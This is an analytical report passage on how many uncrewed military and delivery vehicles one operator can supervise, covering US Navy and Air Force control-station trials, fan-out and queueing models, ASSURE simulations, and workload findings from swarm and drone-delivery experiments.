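A lost link is a harder problem. If the operator sends the order and gets no reply, the aircraft may never have received it, or may be on its way to the bridge with a broken transmitter. The operator could send a second aircraft, but it might end up in the same airspace as the first, and if the operator waits, the bridge may not get photographed. Designers can reduce the risk by giving each order a number and an expiry time, so that an aircraft does not carry out the same order twice or start on an old one hours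 later. The operator still needs to know what each type of aircraft does when it loses contact, which can differ between makes.

Separate secrecy levels can block a request even when every link works. The best aircraft for the bridge may be a stealthy one whose position is secret, while the request arrives on a less secret network. Software on that network cannot offer an aircraft it has no permission to show. Special equipment can check messages and pass them between networks, which is easier with fixed fields than with free text. Where no approved connection exists, a person with access to both networks has to read the order on one screen and retype it on the other.

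### Linking the CMCC with a Navy system

The best-documented trial between the CMCC and another service's control system took place at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in August 2016. The Air Force, Navy and Army rehearsed evacuating casualties with an uncrewed K-MAX helicopter and an uncrewed ground vehicle. NAVAIR's *Navy's common control system validates interoperability during Tri-Service demo* reports that the CMCC and the Common Control System exchanged mission plan information, including simulated casualty collection points, treatment facilities and routes. An Army controller then showed this information to a medic, along with the casualties' vital signs.

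The trial is good evidence that the CMCC could share plans with a system built to different standards, but this took special work. A company called Neya wrote the interfaces, and Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems used them to develop the exchange. Ernst's slides from five months earlier had described a casualty evacuation project in which the two systems would control an aircraft and a ground vehicle. NAVAIR's account of the trial does not mention the CMCC controlling either vehicle.

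In another demonstration with a K-MAX and Neya's tablet software, a person who had never controlled an uncrewed system handled the helicopter and a ground vehicle at the same time after one hour of familiarisation, Marine Link reported. The claim comes from a demonstration of the developers' own product and includes no measure of how well the newcomer did. It suggests that a common display can be quick to learn, but an hour is unlikely to prepare anyone for an engine failure.

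The Common Control System had already worked with a real underwater vehicle. In December 2015, operators from a Navy submarine squadron used the system to run several missions with the vehicle in Puget Sound, Washington State. They sent plans by radio to the vehicle's own controller, and the vehicle reached its target areas and collected pictures. The tests show that the software could be used outside aviation. NAVAIR's *Navy's UxS Common Control System completes first live demonstration* reports that the programme's head, Captain Ralph Lee, said they also proved that operators in one global centre could command underwater vehicles anywhere, but a trial with one vehicle in one stretch of water is too limited to prove that.

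### The MQ-25 control stations

The Navy has since built a control station for the MQ-25A Stingray, an uncrewed aircraft from Boeing that will refuel fighters from aircraft carriers. Engineers tested an early version, the MD-5, in April 2017 with a truck standing in for the aircraft. Operators used a camera and changed the mission during the test. According to NAVAIR's *MQ-25 program validates future mission control system through simulated test*, the station incorporated the Common Control System and ran other suppliers' software alongside it. Accounts from 2024 onwards name a Lockheed Martin product, MDCX, as the station's mission planning and control software.

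The station first controlled an aircraft in flight on 5 November 2024, when Navy pilots in Maryland used it to command an MQ-20 Avenger over California through a network of low-orbit satellites (NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy, General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station*). The station was intended for Boeing's aircraft, but General Atomics, a competitor, makes the MQ-20. Although the pilots controlled only one aircraft, this is stronger evidence of control across makes than the Fort Dix trial because they sent flight commands to a real aircraft.

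The carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt received the first operational shipboard version, the MD-5C, in March 2026, and USS Ronald Reagan received another in August. Lockheed Martin announced that the second delivery had doubled the Navy's capacity to operate the MQ-25A, in a release that Seapower Magazine carried as *U.S. Navy Doubles UAS C2 Capacity with Second MD-5C* (2026). The company was counting ships with a station, so its claim doesn't show how many aircraft each station or operator can handle. Its claim of "multi-platform control" could mean controlling several types in turn or several aircraft at once.

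On 19 October 2026 the Navy announced that the Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific, had controlled an MQ-25A more than 3,400 kilometres away. The announcement, reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), places the aircraft at Boeing's site in Illinois but does not mention a flight. Satam (2026) wrote in *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan* that it took off from there. The test showed that a ship under way could connect to a distant aircraft, but the ship may have controlled it only while it was on the ground.

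The stations are well ahead of the aircraft. In October 2026, the MQ-25 still faced precision-landing trials and tests in a carrier's airspace, and Boeing expected the first production deliveries in 2029, according to Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that a month later the Navy was still preparing to send an MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time.

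In October 2026 Airbus said that operators in separate places had controlled an uncrewed version of its UH-72 helicopter during the aircraft's seventh series of flight tests (Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026)). This is useful if one site loses its link or its crew needs relief, but it is the reverse of controlling many vehicles from one site.

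### British centres for mine hunting and submarines

Britain's defence procurement agency, DE&S, has given the UK branch of the French company Thales a £10 million contract for mobile control centres from which sailors can direct mine-hunting vehicles at a safe distance. They build on a portable centre that Thales had already delivered, with software to plan and control missions and analyse the results. According to DE&S's *New Remote Control Centres support hybrid Royal Navy*, the new centres should control several vehicles at once. Thales must also work under the defence ministry's direction with three other suppliers to connect their vehicles and software. These are contract requirements, and DE&S gave no operator-to-vehicle ratio or trial results.

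In a July 2025 trial over a much greater distance, staff in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine, in UK waters more than 16,000 kilometres away. The Royal Navy (2025) said it had successfully tested communication with the submarine while it was submerged. Communication with submerged vehicles is usually slow or occasional because ordinary radio waves travel only a short way through seawater. The Royal Navy did not publish which commands the staff sent, how long the commands took to arrive or how many people took part.

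The exercise was part of AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) lists the partners' aims for 2026, which include a shared approach to command software, a common basis for autonomy and a shared test environment. The partners had therefore shown that one country could control another's submarine before they had a common system for managing their growing variety of vehicles. They may have needed a special connection for Excalibur, as the engineers did at Fort Dix.

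### One screen, the same decisions

With a common screen, crews don't have to learn a new set of menus for every type of vehicle, and the centre can buy one kind of console with one stock of spare parts. Crews still have to learn how the vehicles differ, because two aircraft may look identical on the map even if one can circle for a day and the other has to land in three hours.

The standards do not cover training and procedures either. The third edition of STANAG 4586 left out operators' proficiency and units' plans for sharing aircraft, and NATO warned in it that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". Two countries whose stations connect perfectly could still disagree about who may divert an aircraft from a convoy to a bridge.

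A common screen does not change how often each vehicle needs a decision. Four aircraft that each need one every ten minutes need 24 decisions an hour, whether they share a screen or have one each. A good display may shorten each decision, because the operator spends less time looking for the fuel gauge. To reduce the number of decisions, the centre would have to let software make some of them or give the aircraft tasks that need fewer.

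## How many vehicles can one person supervise, according to the models?

One person can make 24 decisions in an hour if each takes one minute, but not if each takes three minutes. Models of this problem start from how long a vehicle can operate without the operator's attention and how long the operator must spend on it when it needs attention. The Air Force has not published either figure for the CMCC, so any worked example must use illustrative numbers.

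### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its user chooses until a tree or a rock blocks it. The user can do something else while it drives, but once it stops, it makes no progress until the user comes back. The performance of other vehicles declines gradually, so someone has to decide how much decline is acceptable.

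Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to deal with one vehicle before turning to another.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 30. Each cycle lasts 270 seconds, and the aircraft occupies the operator for 30 of them, or one ninth. Nine such aircraft would fill the operator's time exactly. In general:

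fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Here 240 / 30 is 8, and adding 1 gives 9. Eight aircraft fly unattended at any moment while the operator deals with the ninth.

Doubling the neglect time raises the fan-out to 17, and so does halving the interaction time. A designer can therefore improve either the vehicle or the controls, but a gain in one may be offset by a loss in the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but its user could spend so long writing the orders that nothing would be gained.

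Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, preferred the term "interaction effort" because most of the work happens in the user's head. The user has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, decide what it should do and turn that decision into commands. Timing the user's actions at the console captures little of this. They therefore proposed measuring fan-out directly and calculating interaction effort from it, a method they also used themselves. To measure fan-out, researchers can add robots until another one no longer improves the result, or give someone too many robots and count how many are performing acceptably at any moment. If a test shows that one person can handle five aircraft with a neglect time of 240 seconds, each must require about 60 seconds of effort, even if the operator touches the controls for only 30.

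### Adding the waits

An operator can supervise nine aircraft only if they need help one after another, exactly 30 seconds apart, and the operator responds to each immediately. This leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, changed the formula to allow for delays.

A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is still working out how to help it, because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell call these interaction waits, queue waits and waits from lost situation awareness. Their formula is:

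fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

"Waiting time" covers only the time an aircraft spends in the queue or with a problem the operator hasn't noticed. Interaction time already includes the wait while the operator thinks, so adding it to waiting time would count it twice. If each aircraft waits 30 seconds per cycle, the example becomes 240 / 60 + 1, and the fan-out drops from nine to five.

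Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. The aircraft took off with their routes and targets already planned. Participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

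Problems that participants didn't notice caused the longest waits, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 in the queue. Some participants forgot to order an attack and left the aircraft circling, and others let an aircraft fly into a danger area. The researchers recorded a wait as unnoticed when an aircraft needed help and the participant was not doing anything else. That may overstate the problem a little, since it would include time when a participant had seen the trouble but was still thinking about it.

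Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that participants used. The drop was smallest under management by exception, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds. With another version of the software, the revised formula showed that participants were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft, which the original formula did not reveal.

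Only three people used each version, and none had operated an uncrewed aircraft in service, so the percentages are rough. The order of the three waits is more convincing because they differ by so much. That order suggests that a centre might gain more from helping operators notice trouble than from helping them fix it faster.

### One operator as a queue

The revised formula needs a waiting time, but that depends on the number of vehicles. A queueing model can calculate it. Engineers use the same model for a mechanic who looks after a row of machines. Each machine runs until it breaks down, waits for the mechanic and then runs again.

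In this example, one operator supervises six aircraft. The average times are still 240 and 30 seconds, but both times now vary at random, following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. The operator helps one aircraft at a time, in the order they call.

The calculation compares how often the operator has no aircraft to deal with, one aircraft, two aircraft and so on. When no aircraft is calling, any of the six can call, each once every 240 seconds on average, and the operator clears a call in 30 seconds. Having one aircraft to deal with is therefore 6 × 30 / 240, or 0.75, times as likely as having none. Five aircraft can still call, so having two is 5 × 30 / 240, or 0.625, times as likely as having one. Continuing to six gives relative weights of 1, 0.75, 0.469, 0.234, 0.088, 0.022 and 0.003, which add up to 2.566. The operator is free for 1 / 2.566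 of the time, or 39 percent, and busy for the other 61 percent.

An operator who is busy 61 percent of the time and takes 30 seconds per call completes about 73 calls an hour, or 12.2 for each aircraft. Each aircraft's cycle therefore lasts 295 seconds. The aircraft spends 240 of those seconds flying alone and 30 on the call, which leaves an average wait of 25 seconds.

The same calculation works for other numbers of aircraft:

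| Aircraft | Operator busy | Average wait | Aircraft flying acceptably, on average | Longest wait if all call at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 7 s | 2.6 | 60 s |
| 6 | 61% | 25 s | 4.9 | 150 s |
| 9 | 83% | 57 s | 6.6 | 240 s |
| 12 | 95% | 110 s | 7.6 | 330 s |

Because calls come in bunches, an operator with nine aircraft, the number the simple formula allows, is idle 17 percent of the time, yet each aircraft waits nearly a minute per call. Adding three more aircraft increases the number flying acceptably by only one. In experiments, performance suffered when operators were busy more than about 70 percent of the time, as this operator would be with eight aircraft.

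The queue also shows that the limit given by the revised fan-out formula changes with the number of vehicles being supervised. With five aircraft, the average wait is 18 seconds and the formula gives a limit of six. With six aircraft, the wait is 25 seconds and the limit falls to 5.4. Waits measured with four aircraft, as in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, therefore don't reliably predict how someone would manage eight.

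The last column of the table matters most in an emergency. If all six aircraft need help at the same moment and each takes 30 seconds, the last waits 150 seconds. In the random model, all six need the operator at once only 0.1 percent of the time, or about 30 seconds in an eight-hour shift. But in this model the aircraft need help independently of one another. In practice, a storm or a failed satellite link can affect all six together, and the average wait of 25 seconds does not apply then.

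### The ASSURE simulations

Simulations can include things that are hard to put in a formula, such as several types of vehicle, rest breaks and accidents. For example, Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how researchers modified an MIT simulation of mixed vehicles to include something to protect and several enemies at once.

ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ran a much larger project called A26. The FAA, which regulates US civil aviation, wanted evidence on whether to relax its ban on one person operating several drones. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reports the results of A26, which simulated two very different jobs.

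In one, a supervisor in an office watches up to 100 identical delivery drones, each making its own delivery. In the other, a supervisor near a wildfire directs a team of up to 11 drones of two types. Some drop small spheres that ignite vegetation ahead of the fire to stop it from crossing a ridge, and the rest watch the area with sensors.

The team used IMPRINT Pro, a US Army program, to model the work without human participants. The program breaks a job into small tasks, each with a duration and scores for its demands on sight, thought, hands and so on. It combines these scores into an overall workload and treats anything above 60 as overload.

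IMPRINT Pro normally adds the same workload for every extra drone. The researchers thought this unrealistic for highly autonomous drones, but they could not find suitable workload data for teams larger than about 10 to 15. They turned to research on how people search a display and adopted a logarithmic rule, in which each new drone adds less than the one before. For the delivery job, where watching one drone scores 24.5, the rule is:

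workload = 24.5 × (1 + 0.5 × ln N)

N is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. The workload is about 53 with 10 drones and about 81 with 100. It passes 60 at the 19th drone.

That limit depends heavily on the value of 0.5. The team compared values from 0.3 to 1.0 and chose 0.5 based on earlier research and field work by Julie Adams, the report's first author. The supervisor could watch 125 drones without passing 60 if the value were 0.3, but only four if it were 1.0. Because the result varies so much, the simulation cannot establish how many drones a person can watch, and ASSURE did not claim that it does.

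The delivery model makes the job easier in several other ways. It covers only the flight to the customer and back, leaving out take-off, delivery and landing. The drones fly low in good daytime weather, mostly away from crowded areas, and the supervisor rarely has to do anything but watch. A setting of 100 drones also doesn't always put 100 in the air. Flights last at most 20 minutes, so if one drone takes off every 30 seconds, no more than 40 can be flying at once.

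Watching many drones still takes time. In the model, the supervisor looks at each drone for 1.4 seconds, a figure taken from air traffic controllers watching up to 20 aircraft. At that rate, looking at 100 drones takes 140 seconds. Without an alarm, a drone that got into trouble just after the supervisor looked at it could go unnoticed for more than two minutes.

In 8,875 runs without accidents, workload depended mainly on how many drones the supervisor had and how many took off together. The lengths of shifts and breaks made almost no difference, as expected, because the simulated supervisor never got tired. When the team added a standard fatigue model, the effect on workload was still negligible. ASSURE suggested measuring how long tasks take instead, and wanted to try other fatigue models.

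### What happens when something goes wrong?

ASSURE then added three kinds of unexpected event to the delivery job: a lost control link, a mid-air collision and an emergency that closes part of the airspace. Each event had an easy version, in which the supervisor passes the problem to a specialist, and a hard version, in which the supervisor handles it.

Lost links and collisions raised workload more in the hard version. The airspace emergency lowered it in both versions because drones landed or went to the specialist, leaving the supervisor fewer to watch. The model also cut workload by 10 percent when the supervisor's attention lapsed. A low workload score can therefore mean that the job is easy, that the drones are on the ground, or that the supervisor is not paying attention.

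The easy version depends on specialists whom the team did not model. Industry experts told ASSURE to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, and thought the drones would handle most of these themselves. At that rate, a company with 5,000 drones would have about 700 events a day. If only a tenth of them needed a person, the specialists would have about 70 cases a day, and an accurate operator-to-vehicle ratio would have to include the specialists.

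The model also left out the hardest cases. In the model, events never happened at the same time or led to further events, and the supervisor finished handling one event before going back to watching the other vehicles. ASSURE listed these as gaps for later work.

Only the wildfire simulation mixed types of drone, and it had no unexpected events, so neither simulation tested the two conditions together. The team ran the wildfire simulation with 4, 6 and 11 drones, including spares to replace those with low batteries. The supervisor had to check which areas the drones were watching, review their pictures, change how densely they dropped the spheres and extend missions. Workload was very high, and the supervisor was often overloaded even with four drones.

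From its experience in the field, ASSURE suspected that this was too pessimistic. Even so, the contrast with the delivery job illustrates how four drones that need frequent decisions can demand more of a supervisor than dozens that only need watching. The comparison depends on the team's assumptions about each job, and ASSURE wanted to check all its results in trials with real drones and trained supervisors. It had planned to test people in a simulator but dropped this in 2021 to do more modelling.

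### Weak points of the models

Neglect time depends on the mission and the user as well as the vehicle. Olsen and Goodrich's robot runs into trouble sooner where there are more rocks and trees, and people who do not trust a robot step in earlier.

The acceptable level of performance can change the answer even more. Suppose an aircraft keeps track of all its targets just after the operator sets its route, then loses one percent of them every 12 seconds as they move. If the commander accepts 80 percent, the operator can leave the aircraft alone for 240 seconds, which gives a fan-out of nine. With the same aircraft and operator, requiring 95 percent reduces that time to 60 seconds and the fan-out to three.

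Fan-out can rise even when nothing has improved. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time goes up. At half speed, the 240 seconds in the example become 480 and the fan-out becomes 17, but 17 robots at half speed cover no more ground than eight and a half at full speed.

Like neglect time, interaction time varies. It includes catching up with what an aircraft was doing, which takes longer with more aircraft because there is more to search through and remember. If each additional aircraft adds three seconds to every interaction, the limit in the example drops from nine to six. Olsen and Goodrich thought this need to catch up was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. They expected it to be worse with robots of different types, because the user also has to remember what each type can do. This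 is a reason for caution about a mixed fleet like the CMCC's.

The formulas also assume that the operator deals with vehicles one by one, which isn't true for swarms. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Northrop Grumman built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021 one user controlled 174 vehicles with it, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. If each interaction took 30 seconds, the fan-out formula would require each vehicle to operate unattended for nearly an hour and a half between interactions. The user avoided this by giving orders to groups.

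Group orders do not always save effort. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box from different corners. The operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. Supervising two robots that depend on each other this closely can take more than twice the effort of supervising one.

Long emergencies are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose that once in a hundred hours, one of the six aircraft in the queue has an engine failure that occupies the operator for ten minutes. This barely changes the operator's average utilisation, but during those ten minutes four or five of the other five aircraft will probably need help and not get it.

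Answering calls in order of urgency would help if someone or something could tell which are urgent, though the less urgent aircraft would wait longer. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warned in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time could have catastrophic consequences, and they worked on software to direct the operator's attention.

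### When are six aircraft too many?

A ratio such as 1:6 is meaningful only if the task, the autonomy of the vehicles and the performance the mission requires are also stated. In the queue with six aircraft, the average wait is only 25 seconds, but about 11 calls an hour wait more than a minute. That number falls to one or two an hour with three aircraft, or to two or three with six aircraft if software doubles their neglect time.

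Eleven delays of a minute or more may not matter if the aircraft are photographing bridges for a report due that evening, and the operator could probably take on more aircraft. But even one such delay an hour could be too many when the aircraft are protecting troops under fire, so the operator may have to supervise only one.

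## What do experiments and field trials show about workload and attention?

A queueing model can predict how long an aircraft will wait for its operator, but not how rushed the operator will feel or which warning they will overlook, so researchers also have to watch people doing the job. There are no such measurements from the CMCC, so the evidence comes from simulators, an Army training ground and the pilots of a drone delivery company.

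### Measuring workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people how hard they are working. Many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which participants rate a job for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They usually fill it in afterwards, so an operator who struggled for three minutes in an otherwise quiet hour gives one set of ratings for the whole hour, which obscures the peak.

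Asking for ratings during the task avoids that problem but interrupts the work, and the busiest moments are the hardest to measure. In a swarm trial described below, an experimenter asked for workload ratings about every ten minutes. During one difficult shift, only one request came during very high workload, and it went unanswered amid the distraction.

Researchers can also give participants a second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Participants press it more slowly if the aircraft take most of their attention. The light adds work of its own, though, and some people will neglect an aircraft to answer it. Radio calls are a more natural test because answering them is already part of the job. NASA and Wisk Aero, an autonomous aircraft developer, timed such communications in a simulation of one supervisor with three aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator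 for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes the measures but gives no results.

Software can continuously estimate workload from sensors that record heart rate, breathing, voice and pupil size without interrupting anyone. But nervousness also raises heart rate. At the start of a demonstration for important visitors, sensor readings put one swarm commander's physical workload at 61 out of 100, which counts as overload. The commander was doing nothing strenuous but had reported a great deal of stress.

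Utilisation is the share of an operator's time spent on tasks that demand action. It is easy to calculate from a computer log, which doesn't record looking or thinking. An operator who spends ten minutes studying a map to decide whether two aircraft will collide may have a utilisation of almost zero during that time.

Situation awareness needs its own measures. Researchers often measure it by interrupting participants to ask what is happening or what will happen next, but the scores depend on how hard the questions are. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* instead timed how long pilots took to look at a vehicle when asked where it was. A pilot who responds quickly knows where the vehicle is but may not realise that it is running out of fuel.

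### Two aircraft and sixteen missiles

In the early experiments, people operated few vehicles but had a lot to do with each. Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, used one simulated aircraft. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, used two.

In 2005 the same three researchers published *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a study in which 36 licensed pilots flew simulated missions with one aircraft and with two. The pilots had to guide each aircraft along its route, search for targets and watch for system faults. All three tasks are visual, and a pilot studying a lorry on the camera picture can't also see a gauge drop. The pilots performed better when a sound announced the faults or an autopilot flew the aircraft, because the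 tasks then interfered less with one another.

The experiment required hand flying, which most current systems would automate, so it provides little evidence about how many modern aircraft one pilot can handle. The interference is still relevant, because an operator with two camera pictures to study can still look at only one at a time.

Two years later, Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* reported a test of a very different job. In it, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves. When an urgent target appeared, the participant had to choose a missile already in the air and redirect it, while also handling other tasks.

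With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with studies of air traffic control, which had found a similar decline when controllers had 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11.

Participants could handle more missiles than the pilots could handle aircraft because each missile needed only an occasional change of target. Nobody had to search its camera feed or bring it back. Planning software could now suggest which missile to use, so the limit of 16 missiles, like the limit of two aircraft, is not fixed.

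### How firm is the 70 percent limit?

Cummings and Guerlain's results also suggested that performance falls significantly once utilisation passes 70 percent. They thought this limit might apply to other jobs and could help planners decide how many people a system needs.

The 70 percent figure is approximate. The experiment used three fleet sizes, so it can show that problems began between 12 and 16 missiles, but not that they began at 70 percent rather than 65 or 75. It also tested only one task with one set of controls.

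Later work by Donmez, Nehme and Cummings fits a gradual decline better than a sudden one. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2010), they tested 74 people with a simulated team of mixed vehicles. The busier the participants were, the longer vehicles waited for their attention. When they added this relationship to a simulation of the job, the simulation matched the participants' results more closely and made better predictions for other vehicle teams.

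Even an operator who never tired or lost track would cause longer delays as utilisation rose. In the earlier queueing example, the operator is busy 61 percent of the time with six aircraft, 69 percent with seven and 76 percent with eight. The average wait rises from 25 seconds to 34 and then 44, with no sudden change at 70 percent. Human slowness lengthens the waits further, but queueing alone accounts for part of the decline that researchers see near 70 percent.

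The figure also depends on what counts as "busy". If watching a screen counted as busy time, a conscientious operator would be near 100 percent all day. Planners can use the 70 percent figure as a warning to leave some slack, but it is not a fixed property of the human mind.

### The cost of switching

Operators can spend a good share of their time catching up on what each aircraft is doing. An operator who makes 24 decisions an hour and needs 20 seconds to catch up before each one spends eight minutes of that hour on recall.

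Software can add to the switching by prompting the operator too often. The experiment in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* compared three rates of replanning in a simulation where a person supervised software that assigned tasks to a group of vehicles. Rapid replanning could raise the operator's workload so much that the system performed worse. Performance was also poor when operators disagreed with the software's timing for considering new plans.

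Interruptions from people cause similar trouble. In a simulation designed by Oregon State University, certified pilots each supervised four large aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, but the airport had no control tower. The pilots had to respond promptly to radio orders from an "air boss", who coordinated the aircraft. They also had to listen to other pilots in the area and keep clear of their aircraft.

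The pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations, according to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*. Their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at the same time from places far apart. The university did not say how much worse their performance got.

ASSURE's model of a different wildfire job had predicted that a supervisor would often be overloaded with four drones. The pilots' success somewhat supports ASSURE's suspicion that its model was too pessimistic, though the two jobs differ too much for a direct comparison. The pilots had difficulty with two distant intruders because one part of the map shows both aircraft if they approach from the same side, but if they approach from opposite sides, the pilot has to stop watching one to check the other.

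### One commander and 100 robots

The strongest field evidence for very large numbers of vehicles comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small robots in mock towns. Its last exercise was at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Northrop Grumman's team, whose user controlled 174 vehicles, took part, as did a team led by Raytheon BBN that measured its commanders' workload.

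Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Julie Adams also led the ASSURE project. The Raytheon team's swarm combined small wheeled vehicles with several types of drone. On most of the main days, it had 80 to 95 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the town. To inspect a building, the commander pointed at it and chose a "tactic" from a menu. Software could then pick nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The team had also prepared mission plans, so the commander could launch dozens of vehicles with one signal. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small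 adjustments to it.

Sensors and software estimated workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more meant overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level. This is 3.1 percent (the paper gives 3.2), or about half an hour in 17 hours. Eight of the 12 shifts had at least one such estimate.

Most of the overload occurred in a few difficult periods. On the day of the visitors' demonstration, the team wanted to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. Vehicles often blocked one another after a mass launch, and a commander would normally wait for the blockages to clear without intervention. With the visitors watching, this commander began issuing new orders early. Estimated workload was in the overload range 16 percent of the time until the visitors left, and less than 5 percent afterwards.

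The longest continuous period of overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network had failed repeatedly, and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. The size of the swarm had little to do with the overload. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

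Both commanders disliked having to pick vehicles one by one. On some shifts real and simulated drones appeared together, and the software that assigned tasks did not separate them, so a commander who chose the wrong drone could launch a real one close to the safety staff. The commander said the team was "flying blind" on another occasion, when it kept giving orders although the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

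Talking to colleagues was another burden. One commander complained that a team member switched rapidly between asking for information and giving new tasks. The other described having to mentally leave the virtual world to understand a request and then become immersed in it again.

These were the first published measurements of their kind from real swarms, but they come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues also had to fill gaps in the data. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they took an average value for visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed on every shift, and some shifts had no usable speech recordings.

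The missing eye data matter most because the commander's job was largely visual. Using an average treats visual demand as the same in every minute, so it can hide a peak. Stress probably raised other estimates. The 3.1 percent figure is therefore rough, and the timing of the difficult periods is better evidence than the exact total.

The "single human" in the paper's title also had a lot of help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger and "revived" drones that simulated enemies had disabled. There were not always 100 vehicles in action at once. In the visitors' 35 minutes, 74 different vehicles took part at some point, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the simulated enemies disabled many vehicles early. The trial shows that one person can direct a very large group towards a shared goal, provided that losing some of the group is acceptable.

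### When the number changes during a shift

An operator may start with ten aircraft, hand two to a colleague and receive four more an hour later. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes in number with 34 people online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

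People tended to rate their workload higher when the number of drones had fallen by two than when it had stayed the same. When the number had risen by two, they rated their workload the same or lower. This pattern was weaker for changes of four drones and disappeared for changes of eight or more. Accuracy changed little after small changes, but it fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

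Hunt and colleagues think that some of the strain of the larger swarm lingers after a small reduction, and that a large change produces a mental "reset". A simpler possibility is that people repeat roughly the rating they gave a few seconds earlier unless the next clip is obviously different. The researchers had predicted that larger jumps would shift the workload ratings more, but the opposite happened, and they proposed the reset only afterwards. They reported no tests of statistical significance.

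The paper's advice to add vehicles gradually is sensible, because accuracy fell after large increases. For the same reason, its suggestion to use a large change to "shock" an operator out of lingering strain looks risky. Spotting a missing colour is also very different from control-centre work, where software could report a lost drone and the operator would have to decide what to do about it.

### Wing's delivery pilots

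Wing's drones need much less from their pilots than the OFFSET swarm did. They make deliveries without help, while the pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather. If either becomes a danger, the pilot can pause the system so that no more drones set off. Pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but rarely do.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six Wing pilots with the company's own simulator and controls. Each pilot did two one-hour sessions. The first had an average of 27 or 31 drones in the air, depending on the pilot, and the second had an average of 76. In each session, a crewed aircraft came near, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad.

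The extra drones made almost no difference to the pilots' estimated workload. It averaged 28.5 and 29.4 in the two versions of the first session and 29.2 in the second, on a scale where 60 marks overload. A model with the same logarithmic rule that ASSURE used had predicted 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one. The researchers attributed the mismatch to the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work.

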